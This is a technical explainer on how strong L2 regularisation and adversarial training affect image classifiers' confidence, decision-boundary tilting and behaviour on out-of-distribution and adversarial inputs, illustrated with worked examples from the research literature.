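# How strong regularisation affects a classifier's confidence and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

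## Confidence, regularisation and inputs outside the training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes these weights until the network labels a set of example pictures well. With each label, the network also produces a confidence between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the chance that the label is right. Regularisation is any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely. Its most familiar form is weight decay, which penalises large weights.

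The training images are a tiny fraction of the inputs a classifier may receive. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits also returns a digit for a photograph of a shoe or a screen of static, sometimes with a confidence close to 1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, argued that much heavier regularisation than usual would make a network confident on fewer of these unfamiliar inputs. Their proposal raises three questions: which inputs a strongly regularised classifier is confident about, how much accuracy is lost by limiting its confidence to inputs closer to the training data, and what sort of input still gets confident wrong answers.

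### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.867.

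Halving the three logits lowers the confidence to 0.665 and doubling them raises it to 0.982, but the label is "cat" every time. A training method that shrinks all the logits can therefore make a classifier much less confident without changing any of its answers.

Adding the same number to every logit, however, doesn't change the confidence. Logits of −96, −98 and −100 also give 0.867, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A picture with very low scores for every class can therefore get the same confidence as one with a high score for its own class. The three probabilities must also add up to 1, so the largest is always at least one third, and softmax has no output that means "none of these".

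### Why every input gets a label

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each number has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible pictures of that size has about 7,400 digits, while the collection contains only 60,000 pictures. Training compares the network's output with the right answer only at the examples, so it places hardly any direct constraint on the output elsewhere. The network still returns ten probabilities for every possible input.

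*Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) described the result as overgeneralisation, meaning that ordinary networks separate classes well but do not confine each class to the area its examples span. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the consequence with a sketch in which a line separates a cluster of squares from a cluster of circles. Confidence grows with distance from the line, so the classifier confidently labels a new point far out on the circles' side, well beyond any circle, as a circle, although it resembles neither cluster.

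A discriminative classifier, the usual kind, estimates p(y|x), the probability of a class y given an input x, but not p(x), the probability of the input itself. Suppose cats and dogs are the only classes and are equally common, and an odd picture is a thousand times more likely to occur among cats than among dogs, but extremely rare among both. The correct value of p(cat|x) is then 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. A perfect estimate of p(y|x) can therefore be close to 1 for an input unlike anything in the training data.

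Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made this difference their leading hypothesis for why networks labelled unrecognisable images with near certainty, and suggested that a model of p(x) might expose such inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, agree that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about where the input came from. For example, a cat–dog classifier may confidently label an aeroplane if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. But they also found a different problem with models of p(x). When they deliberately worsened one such model's fit to familiar image features, it became better at detecting unfamiliar images.

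### Decision region, high-confidence region, data region

People discussing a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs can easily confuse three sets. The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Together, the decision regions of all the classes fill the input space. The high-confidence region is the part of a decision region where confidence exceeds a stated threshold. The data region is where real members of the class lie. No formula gives its boundary, and researchers know it only through samples.

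Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the high-confidence region with the data region for a WideResNet, a common type of deep image network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. To sample the high-confidence region, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's probability for the chosen class passed 0.9. They then computed the samples' participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions that carry a substantial share of the variation. For each class it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. A second estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave 500 dimensions or more for the high-confidence region and about 20 for the photographs.

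The figure of 3,060 is probably due in part to the method. Samples that start as noise keep the spread of the noise, and the search may not move them far because it stops once they cross the threshold. Still, the experiment found high-confidence inputs for every class from random starting points, which would be unlikely if the high-confidence regions lay close to the data.

Salvatore and colleagues note that standard networks often have a confidence of 95% or more on CIFAR-10 test images, while networks built to resist attack have only 60–70% on test images they label correctly. At a threshold of 0.9, then, a typical image of a real cat falls outside a resistant network's "cat" region. Any method that lowers all confidences will shrink the high-confidence region at a fixed threshold, so a smaller region does not prove that the part that remains coincides with the data.

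### Adversarial examples, fooling images and natural unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is a real input altered slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. Formally, given an input x, an attacker looks for a change δ, with size below a limit ε, that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. A common limit for CIFAR-10 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The original image lies in the data region, and the altered image stays close to it.

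A fooling image is made without starting from a real picture. Its maker usually starts from noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the probability of a chosen class, applies the changes and repeats. Galloway and colleagues used 100 such steps for each class. Nguyen and colleagues, who coined the term for images that people cannot recognise, also bred them with evolutionary algorithms. From here on, the term covers any image the search produces, recognisable or not, because Galloway and colleagues accept two responses from a robust model. Either its confidence stays low, since the input is far from any example, or its confidence rises and the noise turns into something that looks like a real member of the class.

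Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source than the training data, and natural ones are not produced by searching for inputs that fool the model. Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on 10,000 digits mixed with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of the world's alphabets. They had first removed characters that looked like digits. The network gave 5,644 images its maximum confidence, 1 to within rounding. These included roughly half of the digits and 343 of the Omniglot characters, or about 1%. Confidence therefore helped distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but no threshold could have excluded all the Omniglot characters.

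Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs vary in difficulty depending on their source. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguish near OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far OOD inputs, which do not. For a CIFAR-10 network, photographs from the related CIFAR-100 dataset are near OOD and handwritten digits are far OOD.

Finding a fooling image by search proves that the high-confidence region contains at least one input that doesn't belong there, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary inputs fall in that region. A test on natural out-of-distribution (OOD) data, such as characters from a foreign alphabet, estimates that frequency for one particular source, but can miss failures that a search would find immediately.

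### Calibration, mean confidence and AUROC

A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security. The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If 600 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have a confidence and accuracy of 0.60, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

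Calibration is a poor measure for inputs that belong to none of the classes. Every prediction on these inputs is wrong, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would have zero confidence, but the confidence of a ten-class softmax cannot go below 0.1. Researchers often report the mean confidence over a test set of such inputs instead, where lower is better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the classifier's confidence as the score, and this score remains the usual point of comparison.

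Regularisation can make a classifier much less confident on unfamiliar inputs without improving how well its confidence separates them from familiar ones, which is what AUROC measures. Suppose three familiar inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.90 and 0.50. The familiar input has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If a regulariser lowers the familiar three to 0.59, 0.55 and 0.30 and the unfamiliar two to 0.50 and 0.20, mean confidence on the unfamiliar inputs halves from 0.70 to 0.35, but the AUROC is still 0.83.

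### What counts as strong weight decay

Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the labels. The L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, every update multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) before applying the correction from the data, which is why the penalty is also called weight decay. With optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient, adding the penalty to the loss produces a different network from shrinking the weights directly.

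Image networks commonly use a λ of about 0.0001 to 0.0005. The experiments on strong regularisation mostly used 0.01 to 0.5, which is 20 to 5,000 times as much. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, used a λ of 0.01, at the low end of this range. They trained on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN collection) with a step size of 0.01 and batches of 128 images for 50 passes through the data. SVHN has about 73,000 training images, so this took about 28,600 updates. Over that many updates, the penalty acting alone would shrink every weight to about 6% of its starting value, compared with 87% at λ = 0.0005. Regularisation is "strong" in this sense when the penalty has a large effect on the size of the weights, alongside the data, and the model fits the training data noticeably less closely as a result.

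*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) tested values both below and above the usual range. The table compares the settings of these 2018 papers. One row includes adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's loss.

| Model and data | L2 strength λ | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* |
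| Small convolutional network, SVHN | 0.01 | *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10, penalty on first and last layers only, plus adversarial training | 0.05 | *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* |
| Linear model, MNIST threes against sevens | 0.05 | *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.5 | *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* |
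| Linear model, MNIST threes against sevens | 3.25 | *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* |

Values of λ are comparable only within one training setup, so the table is not a ranking. The effect of a given λ depends on the step size, the number of updates, the optimiser, the layers it applies to and even the formula (some software leaves out the factor of one half). Usable strengths can differ widely between setups, as results with the L1 penalty show. This penalty adds up absolute weights instead of squares. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that an L1 strength of 0.0025 on the first layer of a deep network was already too large, because training got stuck with more than 5% error on the training set. With an L1 strength of 3.25, 1,300 times higher, the linear model for threes and sevens still made only about 4% errors on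 the test set.

Large networks can be especially sensitive to strong regularisation. The paper that describes the MNIST experiment at λ = 0.5 also reports retraining a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten to a hundred times its normal weight decay. This was still less than the small MNIST network had tolerated, but the WideResNet's test accuracy never passed 30%.

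## How a weight penalty moves the boundary of a linear classifier

Doubling or halving all the logits leaves every label unchanged, but a penalty on the size of the weights can change labels because it leads training to settle on different weights. This effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, where the boundary between the decision regions is flat. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that a single angle describes most of the effect for such a classifier.

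### The score as a scaled distance

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get the score s(x) = w·x + b. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1. The score corresponds to the difference between the two classes' logits, so the probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The points with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions.

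The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary. Write ‖w‖ for its length, or norm, and d(x) for the distance from x to the boundary, counted as positive on the side of class +1 and negative on the other. Then

s(x) = ‖w‖ × d(x).

When w = (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1, and b = 0, the point (1, 1) has a score of 1.4, lies 1.4 from the boundary, and has a probability of 0.80 of belonging to class +1. Doubling w raises the score to 2.8 and the probability to 0.94, but doesn't change the boundary or the point's distance from it. The norm of w therefore determines how fast confidence rises with distance from the boundary, and the direction of w and the ratio of b to the norm determine where the boundary lies.

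Each training example has a label y of +1 or −1, so y·d(x) is positive when x lies on the correct side of the boundary and negative when it lies on the wrong side. Logistic regression, the linear version of a softmax classifier, uses the loss ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖·y·d(x))). A support vector machine (SVM), the other standard linear classifier, uses max(0, 1 − ‖w‖·y·d(x)), which falls to zero once a point is far enough on the correct side. Both losses depend on the norm ‖w‖ because it multiplies the distance, whereas the number of errors for a fixed boundary is the same for every norm. The weight penalty acts through this dependence.

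### What training minimises when the norm is large or small

Suppose the norm is 10. Under logistic regression, a point 0.5 on the correct side of the boundary has a loss of 0.007, and a point 0.5 on the wrong side has a loss of 5.007. Moving the boundary closer to the second point therefore reduces the loss much more than moving it further from the first. For large norms, both losses approach ‖w‖ × max(0, −y·d(x)), which is zero for every correctly classified point. Training then minimises the total distance of misclassified points from the boundary. This is close to minimising the number of training errors, but the two can differ. For example, a boundary that passed through every point would make the total distance zero without separating the classes.

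With a norm of 0.1, the same two points have losses of 0.668 and 0.718. The loss curve is almost straight over this range, and for small norms it approaches

ln 2 − ½‖w‖ × y·d(x).

An extra unit of distance now lowers the loss equally for every point, whether or not the classifier already classifies it correctly. Training therefore maximises the average of y·d(x) over the training set. Tanay and Griffin call this average the adversarial distance, because it measures how far a typical input has to move before its label changes.

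The penalty strength λ determines where training ends up between these extremes. If λ is small, the norm grows until only the misclassified points affect the boundary, whereas a large λ keeps the norm so small that all the data affect it.

### The tilting angle

The average distance has a simple geometric form when the classes have equal numbers of examples. Let i be the average of the examples in class −1, j the average of those in class +1, and u = w/‖w‖ the weight vector scaled to length 1. The distance of a point from the boundary is u·x + b/‖w‖. Averaged over class +1 it is u·j + b/‖w‖, and over class −1 it is u·i + b/‖w‖. The label reverses the sign of the second term, so the constants cancel:

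average of y·d(x) = ½ u·(j − i) = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ.

Here θ is the tilting angle, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. The data fix the distance between the class averages, so training can change the average distance only through θ. The average distance is greatest at θ = 0, where the boundary is parallel to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the closer class average.

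The class averages are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the boundary passes through their midpoint. The last column of the table gives the first average's mirror image across the boundary, which is the nearest point to that average with an equally strong score for the other class.

| Tilting angle | Average distance | Mirror image of (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 60° | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
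| 85° | 0.09 | (−0.98, 0.17) |

When the boundary is not tilted, reflecting one class average across it gives the other class average, so an attacker who wants an equally confident wrong answer has to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. At a tilt of 85 degrees, a move of 0.17 is enough, and nearly all of it is at right angles to the line joining the class averages. If all the data lay on the horizontal axis, the three boundaries would still agree on the label of every example, so accuracy would not distinguish them.

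The example also shows why a penalty on the norm discourages tilting. To give the class averages scores of −1 and +1, the weight vector needs a norm of 1 at 0 degrees and about 11.5 at 85 degrees. The L2 penalty is proportional to the square of the norm, so it is about 130 times as large at 85 degrees.

### Why an under-penalised boundary tilts

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) attribute strong tilts to overfitting. Real training sets contain mislabelled or odd examples that an untilted boundary misclassifies. When the penalty is weak, training lowers the loss by turning the boundary until some of these examples fall on the correct side. The least disruptive way to turn it is towards a direction in which the data vary little, because ordinary examples then hardly move relative to the boundary.

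They computed how few labels this tilting can change when the data is normally distributed. If the variance is 1 in the direction of the weight vector's untilted part and one millionth in the low-variance direction, increasing the vector's tilt towards the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. The low-variance direction must still have some variance, because unusual examples can't stand out along a direction in which all examples are the same.

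Their demonstration used artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class put its weight on the right half alone, with no tilt. The researchers then replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise, so no classifier could be expected to get below 2.5% error on new data. With a suitable penalty, the tilt was about 3 degrees and the training error 2.2%. Without a penalty, the SVM fitted every noise image, which brought the training error to zero and the tilt to about 87 degrees. Barely visible changes to ordinary images could then reverse their classification.

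This example illustrates the mechanism clearly, but its images were built to show it. The correct direction is known and everything else is noise, so handwritten digits are a fairer test.

### The sweep over handwritten digits

Tanay and Griffin (2018) trained 81 SVMs for each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, 3,645 in total, using 3,000 images of each digit. For each pair, they raised λ from 0.1 to 10 million, increasing it by about 26% each time. These values are not comparable with the λ of neural networks.

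Training error was lowest at small λ, test error was lowest at an intermediate value, and the average distance to the boundary was greatest at large λ. As λ fell from its maximum, the boundary first fitted the data better by tilting towards directions of low variance. Eventually it fitted a handful of misclassified training images, but the average distance became very small. The size of the effect depended on how hard the digits were to separate; sevens and nines were harder than zeros and ones.

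In an earlier experiment in their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt angle for classifiers separating threes from sevens. Across seven penalty strengths, the tilt ranged from about 4 degrees at the strongest to about 83 degrees at the weakest, changing almost linearly with the logarithm of the penalty strength. The middle setting had the lowest test error, which suggests that the most accurate classifier was tilted by very roughly 45 degrees, so a tilt is not in itself a fault. As the penalty weakened to the middle setting, the weights turned mainly towards directions in which the digits vary a lot, and accuracy improved. As it weakened further, the weights turned towards low-variance directions, and test error rose while training error kept falling.

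When λ is very large, part of the error comes from the constant b. This constant cancels out of the average distance, so when the norm of the weights is tiny, almost nothing in the loss keeps the boundary between the two classes. Tanay and Griffin give this as the reason for very high training and test errors at the largest values of λ, for example when separating ones from eights. The weights of such a classifier can point in a reasonable direction even though its boundary is in the wrong place.

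Whether an intermediate penalty is best depends on the data. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recounts an earlier result that, for two equally common classes, each normally distributed around its average, the best L2 penalty is infinite, however many examples there are per dimension. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) analyses a related case in which the bound on the error keeps falling as the penalty grows, until it equals the bound for a classifier that averages the labelled examples. These results fit the geometry, because when a class varies equally in all directions, the best direction for the weights is along the line between the averages. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so tilting the weights somewhat away from that line helps.

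The protection also depends on how the inputs are scaled. In the 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin repeated the threes-and-sevens experiment after two common kinds of preprocessing. One rescaled each pixel to the same variance, and the other (whitening) did the same for combinations of pixels. With the penalty chosen for best accuracy, test error was 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly better than before, but the tilts measured in the original pixels were about 86 and 90 degrees. Rescaling stretches the low-variance directions, so a modest weight on the rescaled input corresponds to a much larger weight on the original one. An L2 penalty limits sensitivity only in the coordinates it acts on, and most layers in a deep network act on features the network has computed, not on pixels.

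### Adversarial training as a shift

Adversarial training fits into the same notation. For a linear classifier, the most damaging change of length ε moves each example straight towards the boundary and, if ε is large enough, across it. The altered example is x − εyu, and its score multiplied by its label is

‖w‖ × (y·d(x) − ε).

Galloway and colleagues used this formula to compare the two methods in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. Weight decay scales the loss by changing the factor in front. Adversarial training subtracts ε from every distance, which shifts the data towards the misclassified side.

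Shifting the training inputs a small distance ε towards the boundary also discourages tilting. Suppose the class averages are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and ε = 0.3. If the boundary is untilted, each average is still 0.7 on the correct side after the shift. If the boundary is tilted by 85 degrees, each average starts only 0.09 from it and ends up 0.21 on the wrong side, so even typical members of both classes count as errors during training.

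Galloway and colleagues argue that a model of limited capacity will fail to converge when ε is large, because the shift can then put all the data on the wrong side of any boundary. They see no comparable risk of instability from extreme weight decay, which makes the model underfit but leaves the examples where they are. Their logistic regression on threes and sevens, with pixel values between 0 and 1, failed to train at ε = 0.5.

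The shift becomes too large when ε reaches half the distance between the class averages. The average score after the shift is ‖w‖ × (½‖j − i‖ cos θ − ε), which from that point on is never above zero. Because the logistic loss curve bends upwards, the average loss over the data is at least the loss at the average score, and so at least ln 2. A classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of exactly ln 2, so no other weights can do better. In the worked example, this happens at ε = 1.

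*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved a similar result for linear models with three or more classes and a limit, ε, on the change to each pixel. Above some value of ε, the optimal weights are all zero, so the classifier gives every input the same output.

By contrast, the L2 penalty shrinks the weights towards zero but never removes their direction. For logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and a large λ, the best weights are approximately (j − i)/(4λ). At λ = 10, the worked example gives w = (0.05, 0). The boundary direction is still right, but the classifier gives each class average a probability of only 0.512 for its own class, and increasing λ further lowers this towards one half. This supports the claim that weight decay degrades the classifier more gradually, provided that b is well placed.

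"Unstable" may be too strong a word for a linear model trained with a large shift. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, followed gradient descent with a shift ε larger than the class average, which in effect mislabels the whole training set. Each weight then oscillates around zero. Suppose the class average is 1, ε is 1.5 and the step size is 0.5. A weight just above zero drops to about −0.25, and the next update adds 1.25. Four steps of −0.25 then return it to its starting value, so it has the correct sign in five steps out of six. In one dimension, with a step size of 0.001, a classifier trained at ε = 20 reached 84.06% test accuracy, compared with 84.12% without any shift and a theoretical maximum of 84.13%.

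The weights in that experiment stay within a few hundredths of zero, so a probability computed from the score would be barely above one half. Hayes also found that the result did not hold for non-linear networks on CIFAR-10, and uses it to warn against drawing lessons from such simple models.

Researchers also disagree about how to choose ε during training. Galloway and colleagues recommend at least reducing it as training proceeds, and ideally matching it to each example's distance from its class average. Liu and colleagues instead started at zero and raised ε to its final value. For a small network on MNIST with a final ε of 0.4, one such schedule lowered the ordinary test error from 1.56% to 1.08% and the error under attack from 8.6% to 6.6%, compared with a constant ε. These results support a gradual increase over a constant ε, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a falling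 schedule.

If an attacker may change every input number by up to ε, the most damaging attack uses the sign of each weight to choose the direction of each change. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore compares adversarial training with an L1 penalty. It favours adversarial training because the L1 term sits inside the loss, so its effect can fade once the model classifies an example correctly with enough confidence, whereas an ordinary penalty always applies. Galloway and colleagues reply that this holds only for small ε, because few examples reach the flat part of the loss when ε is large.

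The choice between an L1 and an L2 penalty also matters in practice. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) combined such penalties with adversarial training and found that, when data are scarce, the type of penalty matters more as the permitted changes to the inputs grow.

### Tilt or high dimension?

The tilting account is a reply to an earlier explanation that does not involve overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. If an input has n numbers and the average absolute weight is m, changing every number by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by about 4 for a 28-by-28 image and by 200 for a 200-by-200 image. The difference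 arises because the larger image has 51 times as many pixels, each changed by the same amount.

Tanay and Griffin object that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n, so the ratio between that score and the change an attack makes to it stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and added a little noise. The SVMs for both sizes had 2.7% error. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a change of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Length grows with image width, and that alone would raise 4.6 to about 33, so the attack was about as visible at either size. The black-and-white toy images also support the objection, since a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs had no adversarial examples there.

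However, the enlargement test is an easy one for the tilting account to pass, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours. The larger images have many more pixels but few new ways of differing from one another. If each extra dimension added its own variation, the ratio might not stay constant.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, analysed that case exactly. They counted only consistent attacks, meaning changes that reverse the classifier's answer without altering the score that determines the true label. Their data have d dimensions, vary equally in all of them and have a typical length of about 1. The line between the class averages then points in the correct direction, so the classifier's error in direction is the tilting angle θ. For changes of length up to ε, their formula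 for the probability that a random input has a consistent attack reduces to

2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At a tilt of 60 degrees and ε = 0.1, the probability is about 0.22 with 10 dimensions and 0.99 with 1,000. At zero tilt it is zero for any number of dimensions.

Each side of the dispute was therefore right about one factor. High dimension does this kind of harm only when there is some error in direction, as Tanay and Griffin maintained. But when the data vary in every direction, high dimension turns even a small error in direction into a serious weakness, which Tanay and Griffin could not have seen with their enlarged digits. Vilucchio and colleagues also confirm that where the misplaced weight lies affects vulnerability when the data vary more in some directions than in others. Of classifiers with equal overall alignment,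 the one with its misplaced weight in low-variance directions was more vulnerable.

The formula does not include the norm of the weights, so shrinking them all by the same factor gives no protection. A penalty helps only by changing the direction of the weights. Under the assumptions of Vilucchio and colleagues, even the best possible estimate from a limited number of examples has some error.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a pattern that does not fit easily with overfitting as the cause of the tilt. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, including models trained on separate data, and the models tend to give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an image altered to fool the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Models that had each fitted the odd examples in their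 own training data would be less likely to agree. The hope that a stronger penalty will remove the tilt depends on overfitting being the cause, although the geometry of tilting is the same whatever the cause.

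## How weight decay lowers confidence in deep networks

Weight decay shrinks a linear classifier's scores and rotates its decision boundary. Both effects also occur in deep networks, but the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer, and the boundary is curved, so a single angle cannot describe it.

### Why small reductions compound

A deep network passes its input through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

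Suppose a network has l layers and adds no constants (biases) to its sums. Multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the first layer's output by c. The second layer applies weights that have also changed by a factor of c, so its output changes by c². After l layers, the logits z satisfy

z(x; cw) = c^l × z(x; w).

The table shows the result for a four-layer network that starts with logits of 6, 2 and 0.

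| c | c⁴ | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6, 2, 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 3.94, 1.31, 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.240 | 1.44, 0.48, 0 | 0.62 |

The classifier predicts the first class every time. With 20 layers instead of four, shrinking the weights by 10% would multiply the logits by 0.12 and reduce the confidence to 0.48.

When the weights in every layer shrink by a factor c, the logits keep their proportions only if the biases in layer k shrink by c^k. If all biases shrink by c instead, those in later layers shrink less than the signal from the image, and some predicted labels can change.

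Tanay and Griffin compare this effect to raising the temperature of the softmax, a number t that divides every logit before the exponentials. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In the example, c = 0.7 is equivalent to t = 4.2. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used temperature to correct overconfident networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Their method, temperature scaling, finds the t that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled examples and applies it to a trained network, without changing the predicted labels. If weight decay only rescaled the logits, temperature scaling could produce the same effect without retraining the network with a strong penalty.

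### What changes when training runs under the penalty

The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p, so it is 0.02 for an example with p = 0.98 and 19 times as large, 0.38, for one with p = 0.62. When a penalty keeps the logits small, correctly classified examples therefore continue to influence the weights, as they do in the linear classifier.

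Without weight decay, once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its weights by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit. Guo and colleagues argue that this contributes to overconfidence, because large networks soon fit nearly all their training labels, and further training can then reduce the loss by making them more certain.

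The L2 penalty stops this growth. In the bias-free network, training can settle only where a small rescaling of all the weights no longer lowers the total of loss and penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero at c = 1 gives

λ‖w‖² = l × average of (z_correct − z_mean),

where z_mean is the average of an example's logits, weighted by their probabilities. The difference in brackets is 0.09 for the logits (6, 2, 0) and approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the right answer. Larger weights raise the left side and greater certainty lowers the right side, so the two meet at a finite size. A larger λ moves the meeting point towards smaller weights and less certainty.

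The analysis of the linear boundary also carries over, but only locally. A ReLU network is exactly linear within any region where the same units stay above zero. For a network with two classes, Tanay and Griffin write the score near an image x as

s(x) = ‖∇s(x)‖ × d(x),

where ∇s(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel, and d(x) estimates the distance to the boundary. The gradient's norm does the job that ‖w‖ did in the linear case, except that it now varies from image to image. Weight decay limits all these norms together but cannot set them separately. The distance is also only an estimate, because it assumes that the network stays linear all the way to the boundary. The more the network bends in between, the less reliable it is.

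### The LeNet experiment

To test whether this local argument matters in practice, Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits, one with a λ of 0.0001 and the other with a λ of 0.1. The training was otherwise identical, with 50 passes through the data, batches of 300 images, a step size of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries over part of each update to the next, which here makes the steps about ten times as effective. Acting alone over the 10,000 or so updates, the stronger penalty would have shrunk the weights to less than 1% of their starting values, while the weaker one would have kept them above 99%.

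The strongly penalised network had a final test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other. Its training and test errors were about equal, a sign that it had not overfitted. Its filters (the small patterns of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image) were smoother, and some resembled clean edge detectors. Others had faded to a uniform grey, so they contributed little.

The researchers adjusted each network's softmax temperature so that its median confidence on the test set was 0.95, which removed the difference in the overall size of the logits. They then took one image of each digit and altered it until the network gave the next digit a probability of 0.95, turning 0 into 1, 1 into 2 and so on. Attacks on the strongly penalised network still needed larger changes, and those changes were more meaningful to a human observer. Training under the penalty had therefore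 altered what the network responded to as well as the scale of its output.

The evidence comes from only one network per setting and ten attacked images, with a judgement by eye of what looks meaningful. Still, it contradicts the impression left by *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where an L1 penalty either stalled training or brought no benefit. Tanay and Griffin did not expect their result to extend far, because in their experience weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear. They thought that closer attention to how the logits are scaled might remove this limitation, or that non-linearity might be a fundamental obstacle.

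### Batch normalisation

Many deep image networks use batch normalisation, so shrinking the weights in their normalised layers does not shrink the logits. For each batch of training images, batch normalisation subtracts the average of a unit's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's weights by a positive number c multiplies the values, their average and their standard deviation by c, so c cancels. The network's output therefore stays the same, except for the slight effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

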